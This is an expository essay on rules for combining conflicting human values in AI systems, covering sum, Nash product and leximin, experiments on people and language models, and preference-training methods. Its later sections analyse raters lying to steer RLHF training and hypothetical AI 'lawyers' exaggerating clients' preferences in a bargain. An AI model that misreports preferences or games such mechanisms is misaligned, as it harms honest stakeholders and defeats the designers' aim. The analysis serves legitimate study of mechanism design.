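People's values can drift apart without becoming directly opposed. Tomasik represents a set of values as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each thing people might care about, so directly opposed people have arrows that point in exactly opposite directions. In a space with 100 dimensions, two arrows chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular, which means each person is nearly indifferent to what the other values. Random drift would therefore leave many people competing for resources but few directly opposed. However, hatred of a particular group doesn't arise at random, so this argument is no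 reason to expect it to disappear.

The experiments also can't rule out a small number of fanatics. Suppose researchers tested 24,086 people, as many as in the Karakostas and colleagues survey, and found none who wanted to torment heretics. Even with a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about one in 8,000 at the 95% confidence level, or about a million people worldwide.

How much a million fanatics would matter depends on the fallback. If the fallback is the world without the AI, two people who refuse every deal, like Gregg and Jeff, can block any improvement. If the fallback is a random dictator, and the fanatics would accept resources instead of punishing anyone, the earlier formula, p + p²H, gives them (one in 8,000 people) about 1.6% of all resources in total, even if hell is a million times as bad for everyone else as heaven is good. A designer who uses the random-dictator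 fallback can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the number of fanatics, as long as they are few and willing to trade.

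## Sum, product and minimum tested on people and on language models

Even if few people are directly opposed, a designer has to choose a rule for combining everyone else's values, and the people it affects have to find the results acceptable. Experiments can show which results people prefer and how systems behave when developers train them on each rule.

### The best compromise for three groups

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum and the product directly. They asked adults in the US to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal helped three groups of 33 people by different amounts, for example by making medical visits cheaper or shortening the wait for an appointment. Participants then chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a visit by these amounts:

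| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. In the main set of scenarios, every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. Depending on the condition, participants saw bar charts whose area matched the sum, boxes whose volume matched the product, both, or only the numbers. Each condition had 102 participants.

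| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining proposal | Chose the best proposal when both rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Most people chose the proposal favored by the product rule in every condition, even when the charts were built around the sum. The result without charts is harder to interpret because many of those participants may not have worked through the numbers. When the two rules agreed, only 42% of their answers matched the rules, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

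The main results also can't distinguish the product from leximin. With equal groups and only three possible values, the sum and the product can disagree in just one way. The product is higher when everyone gets 51, and the sum is higher when two groups get 101 and the third gets 1. Leximin ranks all the possible proposals in this design in the same order as the product. The answers therefore show a strong dislike of leaving one group with almost nothing, which supports the product and leximin equally.

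A second set of scenarios used random whole numbers from 1 to 101, for which the product and leximin can disagree. For example, the product prefers outcomes of 10, 100 and 100 to outcomes of 20 for everyone, while leximin prefers the reverse. Moore and colleagues again found more support for the product than for the sum, and report that people also preferred the product to maximising the minimum. The product also did better than a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every size of penalty where the two rules differed. They cite earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which people preferred a higher total to a higher minimum. People's judgements therefore seem to lie between the sum and the minimum, as the product often does.

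### No vetoes and no zeros

None of this tests the case where the product fails. Moore and colleagues excluded utilities below 1 to keep the product from breaking down. They describe the fallback as 1, but they multiply the raw numbers, which amounts to a fallback of 0, so every group gains something from every proposal. If the fallback were 1, the second proposal in the example would have a product of zero, but the third would still give everyone a gain of 50. With either fallback, every scenario in the main set where the rules disagreed had a proposal that helped everyone.

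The design does allow directly opposed groups. Suppose the first proposal in the example saved the first group $101 and the others $1 each. The first and second groups' savings would then add up to $102 under every proposal, so whatever one gained by switching proposals, the other would lose. But both would still prefer any proposal to none, so neither would have a reason to veto one. The fallback lies below their line, as the worst-case point does for A and B.

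The experiment is therefore good evidence about sharing benefits when a decent middle option exists, but it doesn't show that people would let B keep a clinic closed to protect a bare square. Participants never chose between lotteries, so the results also don't show whether people would accept a 60:40 lottery over the monument. Asking for the best compromise instead of the best policy may also have encouraged people to choose the middle option.

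Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written steps for calculating the sum, the product, both or neither. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed in the main set, GPT-4 did better than guessing only when given the steps for the product. It did better on the random numbers, and smaller models were closer to guessing throughout. A model that misses the answer both rules give isn't reliably applying either. These models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

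The choice between sum and product may seldom matter in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets of moral judgements and annotations. The rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7%) in one, 3 of 291 (1.0%) in another and 1,521 of 98,694 (1.5%) in the third. (The paper gives the last figure as 15%, but its counts give 1.5%.) Even 1% is a lot of decisions for a widely used system, and strong opposition is probably overrepresented in the cases where the rules disagree.

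### Training on several groups' ratings

Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

A single reward model can hide a good compromise. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with three answers. Half the raters value the first answer at 1, the second at 0, and the third at slightly less than 1. The other half swap the values of the first two. If each rater picks the answer they value more in each pair, every comparison splits evenly, so the reward model scores all three answers the same. A language model trained on it would choose at random, and the average value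 would be below 2/3. With a separate reward model for each half, the developer could see that both halves are happy with the third answer.

Separate reward models still need a rule to combine them, which again raises the questions of units and zero points. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to every score for one group changes none of its predicted choices, so the ratings don't fix a zero point. They do fix a unit, but it measures how consistently raters choose. A difference of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of about 3 means 95%. Adding up the scores therefore gives more weight to a group that chooses consistently than to one whose members are careless or divided, even if the first group doesn't care more about the outcome.

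Zhong and colleagues define training objectives for the utilitarian sum, the Nash product and the minimum. For the product and the minimum, they set each party's zero at the score of the worst possible answer to the prompt. This applies the worst-case point to one prompt at a time. Their method estimates each party's scores, allows for errors in those estimates, and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result. They prove that the chosen policy approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows, but that the error bound increases in proportion to the number of parties.

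The worst-case point doesn't help directly opposed parties here as it did in the monument example. The policy gives one fixed answer to each prompt, and the objective multiplies the gains for that prompt before averaging over prompts. Suppose A and B can receive only a yes or a no on the monument. Each answer is the worst possible outcome for one of them, so both products are zero. The system can't toss a coin, and it can't trade the monument for the road through the park if the road comes up in another prompt. An answer that gives some weight to both sides could have a positive product, so the method is more promising for wording a reply than for making a yes-or-no decision.

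Zhong and colleagues mention the score of an existing policy as an alternative fallback. For a directly opposed pair, this is worse than the worst-case point because it is feasible. The worst-case point also has a practical drawback, since the product and the minimum require data that cover each party's worst answers as well as the best policy. A developer would therefore need informative ratings of terrible answers.

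The choice of rule may matter little when a model can find something that everybody likes. Zhong and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues, who trained language models to find agreement among people with different views. The sum, the product and leximin produced similar average ratings and similar results for the people who dissented most. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the particular data, and they also object that the experiment ignored the fallback. Both points are reasonable. The fallback would matter most if someone preferred no agreement.

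Some training methods with "Nash" in their descriptions look for a Nash equilibrium rather than a bargaining solution. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that these methods seek a policy whose answers no other policy can beat more than half the time. If sixty raters want the monument and forty don't, "yes" wins 60% of comparisons with "no". Without the penalty for straying from the original model, the equilibrium policy therefore always answers "yes", which is majority rule.

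### Training for the worst-served group

Maximin training is meant to protect minorities that a single reward model would ignore. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model serves a group less well the more the group's preferences differ from everyone else's and the smaller the group's share of the data. Their method sorts raters into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then retraining the models. It then trains the language model in steps, each time raising the score of the group that is currently worst off.

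Their first test used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length. The minority wanted short reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. Ordinary training produced long positive reviews, while maximin training produced short positive ones. The two groups' preferences didn't conflict, since a short positive review fully satisfies both.

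A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 standing in for human raters. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

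| Pair of groups | Maximin training | Single reward model, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Maximin training helped the minority in all three pairs, with little or no loss to the majority. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could be chance, but the minority gained about 10 to 15 points each time.

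The table also provides a rough test for direct opposition. If two groups always disagreed about which of two answers was better, their percentages would add up to 100, ignoring ties. With the single reward model, they add up to between 99.9 and 101, so it lost with one group roughly what it gained with the other. With maximin training, they add up to between 110 and 118. So there must have been answers that both groups preferred to the original, and ordinary training had missed them. The benefit of maximin training here comes from finding shared interests, not from settling a conflict between opposed groups.

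Chakraborty and colleagues compare the groups' scores without subtracting a fallback score for each group, which becomes a serious problem when the groups are directly opposed. Adding a constant to all of A's scores changes none of A's predicted choices, but it can make B the worst-off group and shift the training in B's favour. Unless the developer sets the two zero points deliberately, arbitrary offsets from training the reward models may determine which group is favoured.

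*MPO* (2025) shows that maximin training is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum whose weights make the best achievable total as small as possible. If the weights are instead fixed and equal, and A's and B's scores use the same unit, the scores cancel out and only the penalty for straying from the original model is left. Training then doesn't change the model's behaviour on this question, so the original model serves as a hidden tie-breaker.

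*MPO* also notes practical limitations in both kinds of training and proposes a way to mix preferences as a post-processing step that takes less computation. Cai and colleagues conclude in their survey that training based on welfare rules or bargaining can make results fairer and keep one group from dominating, but that its behaviour depends strongly on the rule. This is a good reason to test any rule on groups with opposed preferences before using it. The experiments above mostly tested groups that could both be satisfied.

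### Bargaining over each update

The Nash product has also worked well in training one model to do several tasks. A self-driving car, for example, must find lanes, detect objects and identify free space. For each task, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to improve performance on that task fastest. The gradients often conflict, and a large gradient from one task can outweigh the others.

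Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each update as a bargain between the tasks. The fallback is to leave the parameters unchanged. If gᵢ is the direction that most improves task i, and the program moves the parameters by a small step d, the task's gain is approximately gᵢ · d, which is positive when the step points partly in that direction. Among all steps up to a fixed length, the method chooses the direction that maximises

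log(g₁ · d) + log(g₂ · d) + … + log(gₙ · d).

With two tasks, this amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them, so a task can't gain influence just because its errors are measured in larger units.

The table compares this method with two others. One reduces the sum of the tasks' errors. The other, MGDA, tends to favour the task with the smallest gradient, much as maximin favours whoever gains least. The figures show how much worse the shared model performed, on average, than a separate model for each task.

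| Benchmark | Sum of errors | MGDA | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 properties of molecules | 177.6% worse | 120.5% worse | 62.0% worse |
| Three tasks on indoor images | 5.6% worse | 1.4% worse | 4.0% better |
| Two tasks on street images | 22.6% worse | 44.1% worse | 6.8% worse |

In a fourth test, a simulated robot learned ten actions, such as opening a window. It succeeded 91% of the time when trained with Nash bargaining, compared with 49% for an ordinary shared model and 90% for separate models. On the molecules, however, the tasks would have done much better with separate models. Measuring gains from the current parameters ensures that each small step helps every task, but not that a task ends up better off than with its own model.

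When two tasks are directly opposed, their gradients point in opposite directions, so any step that helps one task hurts the other. Navon and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the gradients are linearly independent (no gradient is a combination of the others) unless the model has reached a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Two directly opposed gradients always have such an average, so the method treats training as finished.

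This is the same situation as the monument and the clinic. The point counts as stationary even though a third task could improve without affecting the other two, because the weighted average can give that task a weight of zero. The small-interest problem also recurs. Suppose A's and B's gradients have the same length and are almost opposite, with a tiny shared component, and C's gradient is perpendicular to both. The product is largest when the squared length of the step is split 2:1 between A and B's shared direction and C's direction. C then improves at 58% of the rate it could have reached alone, however small the shared component is.

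The benchmarks don't show how often this happens. As with people's values, exact opposition is unlikely to arise by chance in so many dimensions, and engineers choose tasks that they expect one model to do well. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) later uses the method to merge specialised parts of a model and also assumes linearly independent directions. The success of bargaining between tasks is encouraging for stakeholders whose interests overlap, but it doesn't test the method on people who want others to fail for its own sake, because tasks have no such preferences.

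### Negotiators, real and simulated

In records of real negotiations, people often miss the Nash solution. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, note that negotiators often accept an early offer and stop looking for a better one, and that AI models trained on their conversations learn the same habit. The paper's model instead generates a division of the gains and adjusts it to raise the Nash product and keep everyone at or above their fallback.

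The model scored 99.45% for "Nash efficiency" on artificial problems, and 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of human negotiations. No result left anyone worse off than under the fallback. Nash efficiency compares each result with the largest possible product, so it can't assess degenerate problems or show that the model can handle A and B.

*Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) simulates twenty stakeholders negotiating three settings for an AI system: how much disparity between groups to allow, how heavily to weigh harm, and how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Over 150 rounds, Nash bargaining produced a total satisfaction of 2.54. A hybrid that first narrows the options using the median and then applies Nash bargaining produced 4.06, about 60% more. The hybrid reached agreement in every round, while a rule requiring unanimity never did.

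The comparison favours the hybrid partly because it scores the rules by total satisfaction, which the Nash product doesn't try to maximise. A higher total could also hide large losses for stakeholders far from the median. The failure of unanimity is more relevant to direct opposition, since it shows how easily giving everyone a veto can block agreement. But the stakeholders are simulated, so how strongly they oppose one another depends on the simulation's assumptions.

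In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) studied real disagreements among 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people and LGBTQIA2+ people. Twelve of them rated 20 streets from 1 to 4 for inclusivity, accessibility, aesthetics and practicality, and 17 ranked a smaller set of images. Some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave one street a 4 for accessibility, while wheelchair users gave it a 1. Discussion resolved some disputes about facts, such as whether a street had ramps, but other differences remained.

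Mushkani and colleagues propose an AI system that would keep such disagreements visible and adjust each group's weight as negotiations continue. Their evidence supports keeping the groups' views separate, although each group in the published ratings had only two people. The evidence doesn't show that the groups are directly opposed. For example, a ramp could help wheelchair users without making the street worse for anyone else. Cobblestones are a harder case, because some people like how they look but wheelchair users struggle to cross them. Even then, a smooth path beside the cobbles might satisfy both groups. Ratings of existing streets don't measure what either side would give up to get its way.

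In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues train a language model by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. The two copies receive opposing roles from a library of 25 pairs, such as minimising cost and maximising quality, and have up to seven turns to agree on a solution to a dilemma. Another model scores the agreed solution from 0 to 5 for how well it expands people's knowledge, power, vitality and concern for others, and the score is zero if they don't agree. The trained model became much better at resolving conflicts, with no loss of general language ability.

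This scoring gives the negotiators a shared reason to settle, which directly opposed stakeholders lack. Both roles do better under almost any agreement than under none, so the training can't show whether a party should refuse a bad deal. In one dilemma, a hospital has a single ventilator and two critical patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist. The patients may be directly opposed, but neither takes part in the negotiation.

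## Stakeholders who misreport their values

Every rule so far assumes that people's utilities are known. A real AI system would have to learn them from what people say and do. People who expect their answers to shape the outcome have a reason to lie, which can hurt even honest stakeholders.

### Claiming not to need a deal

Suppose the town freezes all spending until A, B and C agree about the monument and the clinic, which have separate budgets. A and B each consider the freeze 1 unit worse than losing the dispute over the monument. If m is the probability that the town builds the monument and h is the fraction of the clinic it builds, A gains 1 + m over the freeze, B gains 2 − m and C gains h. The Nash solution is to build the full clinic and toss a coin to decide whether to build the monument.

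Suppose A falsely claims that the freeze is no worse than a bare square. A's reported gain is then m. The product m × (2 − m) × h is largest at m = 1, so the town builds the monument for certain. Someone who really minded the freeze less would have the same advantage, and the AI can't tell from the reports whether A is lying.

B can restore the coin toss by making the same claim, but both can go further. Suppose A claims to prefer the freeze to any chance of a monument below a, and B claims to prefer it to any chance of a bare square below b. As long as a + b is below 1, the Nash solution is

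m = (1 + a − b)/2,

so each of them gains half a percentage point for every point added to their claim. If a + b exceeds 1, no outcome is permitted and the freeze continues. When both demand 60%, C loses the clinic despite having told the truth.

### Pretending to be a rival's enemy

Stakeholders can also gain by pretending to be directly opposed to others. Suppose C and D want clinics in different districts, share one budget and get nothing if they fail to agree. If both are honest, each gets half. But if C claims to dislike D's clinic as much as C likes their own, the Nash solution gives C three quarters of the budget. C gains by faking the kind of hatred that earned a similar reward for the fanatic who hated seeing heretics eat cake.

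If D makes the same claim, the two appear directly opposed. The clinics must be the same size, so neither C nor D can report a gain at any permitted outcome, and the Nash product is zero whether the town opens two half-sized clinics or none. Pareto optimality can't break the tie, because each claims to value the two outcomes equally. Filtering out hostile preferences would help, since it also removes the reward for faking them.

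*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, someone who knows the other party's preferences can force any single outcome that both prefer to the fallback. The liar reports every alternative as worse than the fallback, so only the desired outcome is left.

In the monument and park road example, honest bargaining gave A and B 0.8 each, compared with 0.2 under the current plan. If A claims that a monument without the road would be far worse for A than the current plan, the Nash solution can include the road with a probability of almost 75%. A then gets about 0.95, and B gets barely more than 0.2. If both parties lie like this, Armstrong expects that they will usually end up with the fallback.

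A lie this precise requires detailed knowledge of the other side's preferences, which is harder to get when billions of people are involved. Capable AI advisers might be good at guessing those preferences, though.

### Each rule rewards a different lie

The table shows how A's reports change the chance of a monument in the town with the spending freeze, if B is honest.

| What A reports | Sum | Nash product | Leximin | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
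|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Tie | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All utilities doubled | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All utilities halved | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The freeze is no worse than a bare square | Tie | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Maximizing the sum of utilities favors people who exaggerate how much they care, while leximin favors people who seem hard to please. Neither lie changes the Nash solution, because it doesn't depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured, but it is very sensitive to lies about the fallback. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts less under the lie in the last row, but A can still push the chance of the monument towards 100% by claiming to prefer the freeze to anything short of a near-certain monument.

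Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 stops people from gaining by doubling their numbers, but they can still lie about their priorities. Suppose A gives the monument a weight of 0.4 and a clean square 0.6, while B gives 0.5 to stopping the monument and 0.5 to a clean square. If both are honest, a clean square without the monument has the highest sum. If A claims weights of 0.6 for the monument and 0.4 for the clean square, a clean square with the monument has the highest sum. A can shift weight away from the clean square without losing it because B's support would secure it anyway.

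Payments don't remove the reason to lie either. Suppose A would pay $300 for the monument and B would pay $100 to keep the square bare. Under the cooperative-competitive value, A pays B $200. If A claims to value the monument at only $150, the payment falls to $125. But if B also lies, claiming the bare square is worth $200, the monument no longer seems worth building, and both lose a deal that would have helped them.

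### A lawyer for every stakeholder

Vanessa Kosoy anticipated this problem when proposing to bargain from a fallback in which everyone dies. Kosoy suggested giving each person a virtual AI lawyer to provide whatever input to the bargain serves that person best. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled manipulators would have no advantage. Kosoy conceded that the result would still differ from the ideal bargaining solution.

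Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, replied that a lawyer has the same incentive to lie as its client. It can claim that some outcomes the client would accept are worse than death, which removes them from the permitted set and may force an outcome the client prefers. Each lawyer would exaggerate until the benefit of a bigger lie no longer justified the added risk of leaving no permitted outcome. Dai concluded that the chance of everyone dying must be above zero. He compared this to an AI race, in which people pursue private benefits without fully accounting for the harm to everyone else.

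The formula for m can be used to estimate how much risk a lawyer would accept. Raising A's claim by ten percentage points raises the chance of a monument by five points if the talks succeed. If A considers everyone dying 100 times as bad as losing the dispute, A's lawyer would accept an added risk of breakdown of up to about one in 2,000 for this gain. If a breakdown would be only as bad as losing the dispute, the lawyer would accept up to about one in 20. Dai likewise argued that if the lawyers know the real consequence of failure is milder than death, they will lie more and the talks will fail more often.

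Small risks also add up. If a thousand people each had a separate dispute that carried an independent one-in-2,000 risk of ending the talks for everyone, the total risk would be about 39%.

Dai's conclusion depends on the lawyers being uncertain about one another. If they could predict each other perfectly, A and B could each demand exactly 50%, and neither would risk asking for more. But a lawyer that is uncertain will ignore the chance of an unusually high demand from the other side if that chance is small enough. With billions of lawyers, some uncertainty seems unavoidable, so Dai is probably right that some risk would remain.

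### Making lies harder to tell

Kosoy agreed that lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and suggested several others:

- A less powerful AI could help make digital copies of people's minds, so that the main AI could inspect their values directly.
- Perfect lie detectors could enforce honesty, though Kosoy wasn't sure they could detect self-deception.
- The AI could learn from data recorded before its existence gave anyone a reason to lie, if those data contain enough information.
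- The AI could start with assumptions about human values that rule out at least the most blatant lies.

The last suggestion would work against someone who claimed that living near a bare square was worse than death. But when death is the fallback, a 1% difference in how much A and B mind dying can settle the dispute under the Nash product, so A doesn't need to lie so blatantly. Few people know how much they mind dying to within 1%, so a lie detector would probably miss this smaller lie too.

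Inspecting minds would reveal such small differences, but it would not stop people from changing their values on purpose. Someone who expected a reward for minding the fallback less could try to actually mind it less, and would then no longer be lying. Older data protect against both problems, although they contain little evidence about choices that nobody faced before advanced AI.

Setting the disagreement point at each stakeholder's worst outcome gives people less to lie about. On a single yes-or-no question, each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, and the only available lies are to claim indifference or support for the other side, neither of which helps the liar. Lying becomes useful again when the AI bundles several issues, which it must do for people to trade concessions.

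### What happens when everyone lies

Economists have studied games in which people choose what utilities to report and a bargaining rule then picks the outcome. The simplest result is about dividing a single good under the Nash solution. Everyone does best by reporting the least risk-averse utility function they can, whatever the others report. If nobody may claim to enjoy risk, they all report utilities that rise in proportion to their share, and the rule divides the good equally. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) credits this result partly to *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979).

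When Ann and Ben divided a pie, Ben got only a third because he was cautious about risk. He can get half by pretending he isn't. In this case, lying corrects for one of the less attractive features of the Nash solution, its penalty for caution.

That reassurance doesn't apply to A and B. Everyone knows that Ann and Ben each want more pie and that getting none is the worst result, so they can lie only about their attitudes to risk. A and B have no attitudes to risk to misreport, because with just two options, a lottery's value always lies on the straight line between them. But they can lie about how bad the fallback is, which the theorem takes as known.

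When there is more than one thing to divide, people can also lie about their priorities. In the monument and road example, A cares mostly about the monument and B mostly about stopping the road. Suppose the AI measures gains from the worst-case point and A falsely reports weights of 0.21 for the monument and 0.79 for the road. The Nash solution then gives A the monument and a 37% chance of the road, which raises A's true utility from 0.8 to 0.87 and cuts B's to 0.51. If B also lies, claiming to care mainly about the monument, the town builds the road but not the monument. Each then gets a true utility of 0.2 because each loses on the issue they care about most.

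Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who divide several goods and may misreport their utilities. One fair way to divide the goods is to give both people equal budgets and let them buy what they want at prices that balance supply and demand. Sobel proves that, under a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, any such division can result from an equilibrium of the reporting game, where neither person could do better by changing their report.

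In such an equilibrium, A and B both report that they care equally about the two issues. Many outcomes then tie for the largest product, including the swap that gives A the monument and B a park without a road. If the tie-break selects that swap, both get 0.8, the same as if they had reported honestly.

Kıbrıs extends the result to larger groups and to public goods such as a clinic. In this version, the fallback is what people already own. At an equilibrium of this kind, people who trade private goods all report the same rates of exchange between those goods. With a public good, each person reports their own value for it, and these values add up to exactly its cost. In both cases, no deal appears to help one person without hurting another. The Nash product of reported gains is therefore zero at every permitted outcome, as it is for directly opposed stakeholders, and the good result depends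 entirely on the tie-break. In the model, people submit a proposed division along with their utilities, and the rule adopts the average of their proposals if that average is among the tied outcomes.

An AI system that handled ties badly could therefore fail even if its users had plenty to trade. Other equilibria may also exist, and Kıbrıs warns that lying can lead to outcomes that everyone could improve on. The extension to public goods requires further conditions even for two people. These theorems show that strategic reporting doesn't have to be disastrous, but they give a designer little reason to expect people to reach the good equilibria unaided.

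### The price of honesty

A random dictator rule picks one stakeholder at random and gives them the outcome they ask for. Stakeholders have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are picked, but they also have no reason to propose a compromise. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite outcome, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and everyone values a compromise at 0.99. Each person's expected utility is 0.01 under a random dictator, compared with 0.99 under the compromise.

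If A and B are the only stakeholders, they lose nothing when the random-dictator point is the outcome, because directly opposed people have no compromise to give up. When stakeholders could gain from compromising with each other, they lose those gains. Using the random-dictator point only as a fallback recovers the gains, but people can then benefit again from pretending to be content with the fallback.

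Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that removing the incentive to lie unavoidably lowers average utility in some cases. They study AI systems trained on the choices of k raters, who may lie to influence the result. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility (1% with 100 raters), however much data the raters provide.

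The proof treats training as voting and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. In the version it uses, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter does badly if everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two fixed options does badly if nobody likes either.

Existing training methods avoid this limit because raters can manipulate them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for the maximin training of Chakraborty and colleagues and for the utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues. In one of their examples, two raters judge two answers, each scored on two features, here called brevity and warmth. One answer scores ½ on both, and the other scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. If both are honest, the balanced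 answer has the higher total, 1 to ¾. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the balanced answer's total falls to ½ and the brief answer wins.

The same lie can keep the Nash product from singling out the balanced answer. Suppose the fallback is a third answer with neither feature. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer has a product of ¼ and the other two have zero. After the lie, all three have a product of zero.

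A single liar can make the utilitarian method's result almost as bad as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody, so the other raters' honest answers do nothing to offset the lie.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives up perfect strategyproofness to get better results. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result given possible errors in the estimates.

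Using the median limits how far a rater can shift the result by exaggerating. If five raters give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 50 instead, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

A rater can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates contain errors, but the maximum gain shrinks as the data grow. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater roughly halves it. More data also improves the policy's guaranteed quality, but adding raters without collecting more comparisons from each can weaken that guarantee, because part of the error bound grows with the number of raters.

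These guarantees assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the AI can adjust each feature independently, for example by making an answer shorter without making it less thorough. The second assumption is strong, because many real disagreements are about trade-offs between features.

Cai and colleagues describe several 2025 studies that design rules for preference training to give raters a reason to be truthful. Some methods pay raters for honesty, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical. Hao and Duan's method gives more weight over time to raters who prove accurate. That makes sense when raters are judging facts, but there is no correct answer to whether A or B should get their way.

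The median ignores how strongly the smaller side feels, which is a particular drawback when stakeholders are directly opposed. When sixty people gave a weight of 0.2 to building the monument and forty gave 0.8 to stopping it, adding utilities left the square bare. The median favours the monument, even if the forty exaggerate how much they care. The guarantee that the method approaches the best total relies on the median being close to the average in a large group, and here it isn't.
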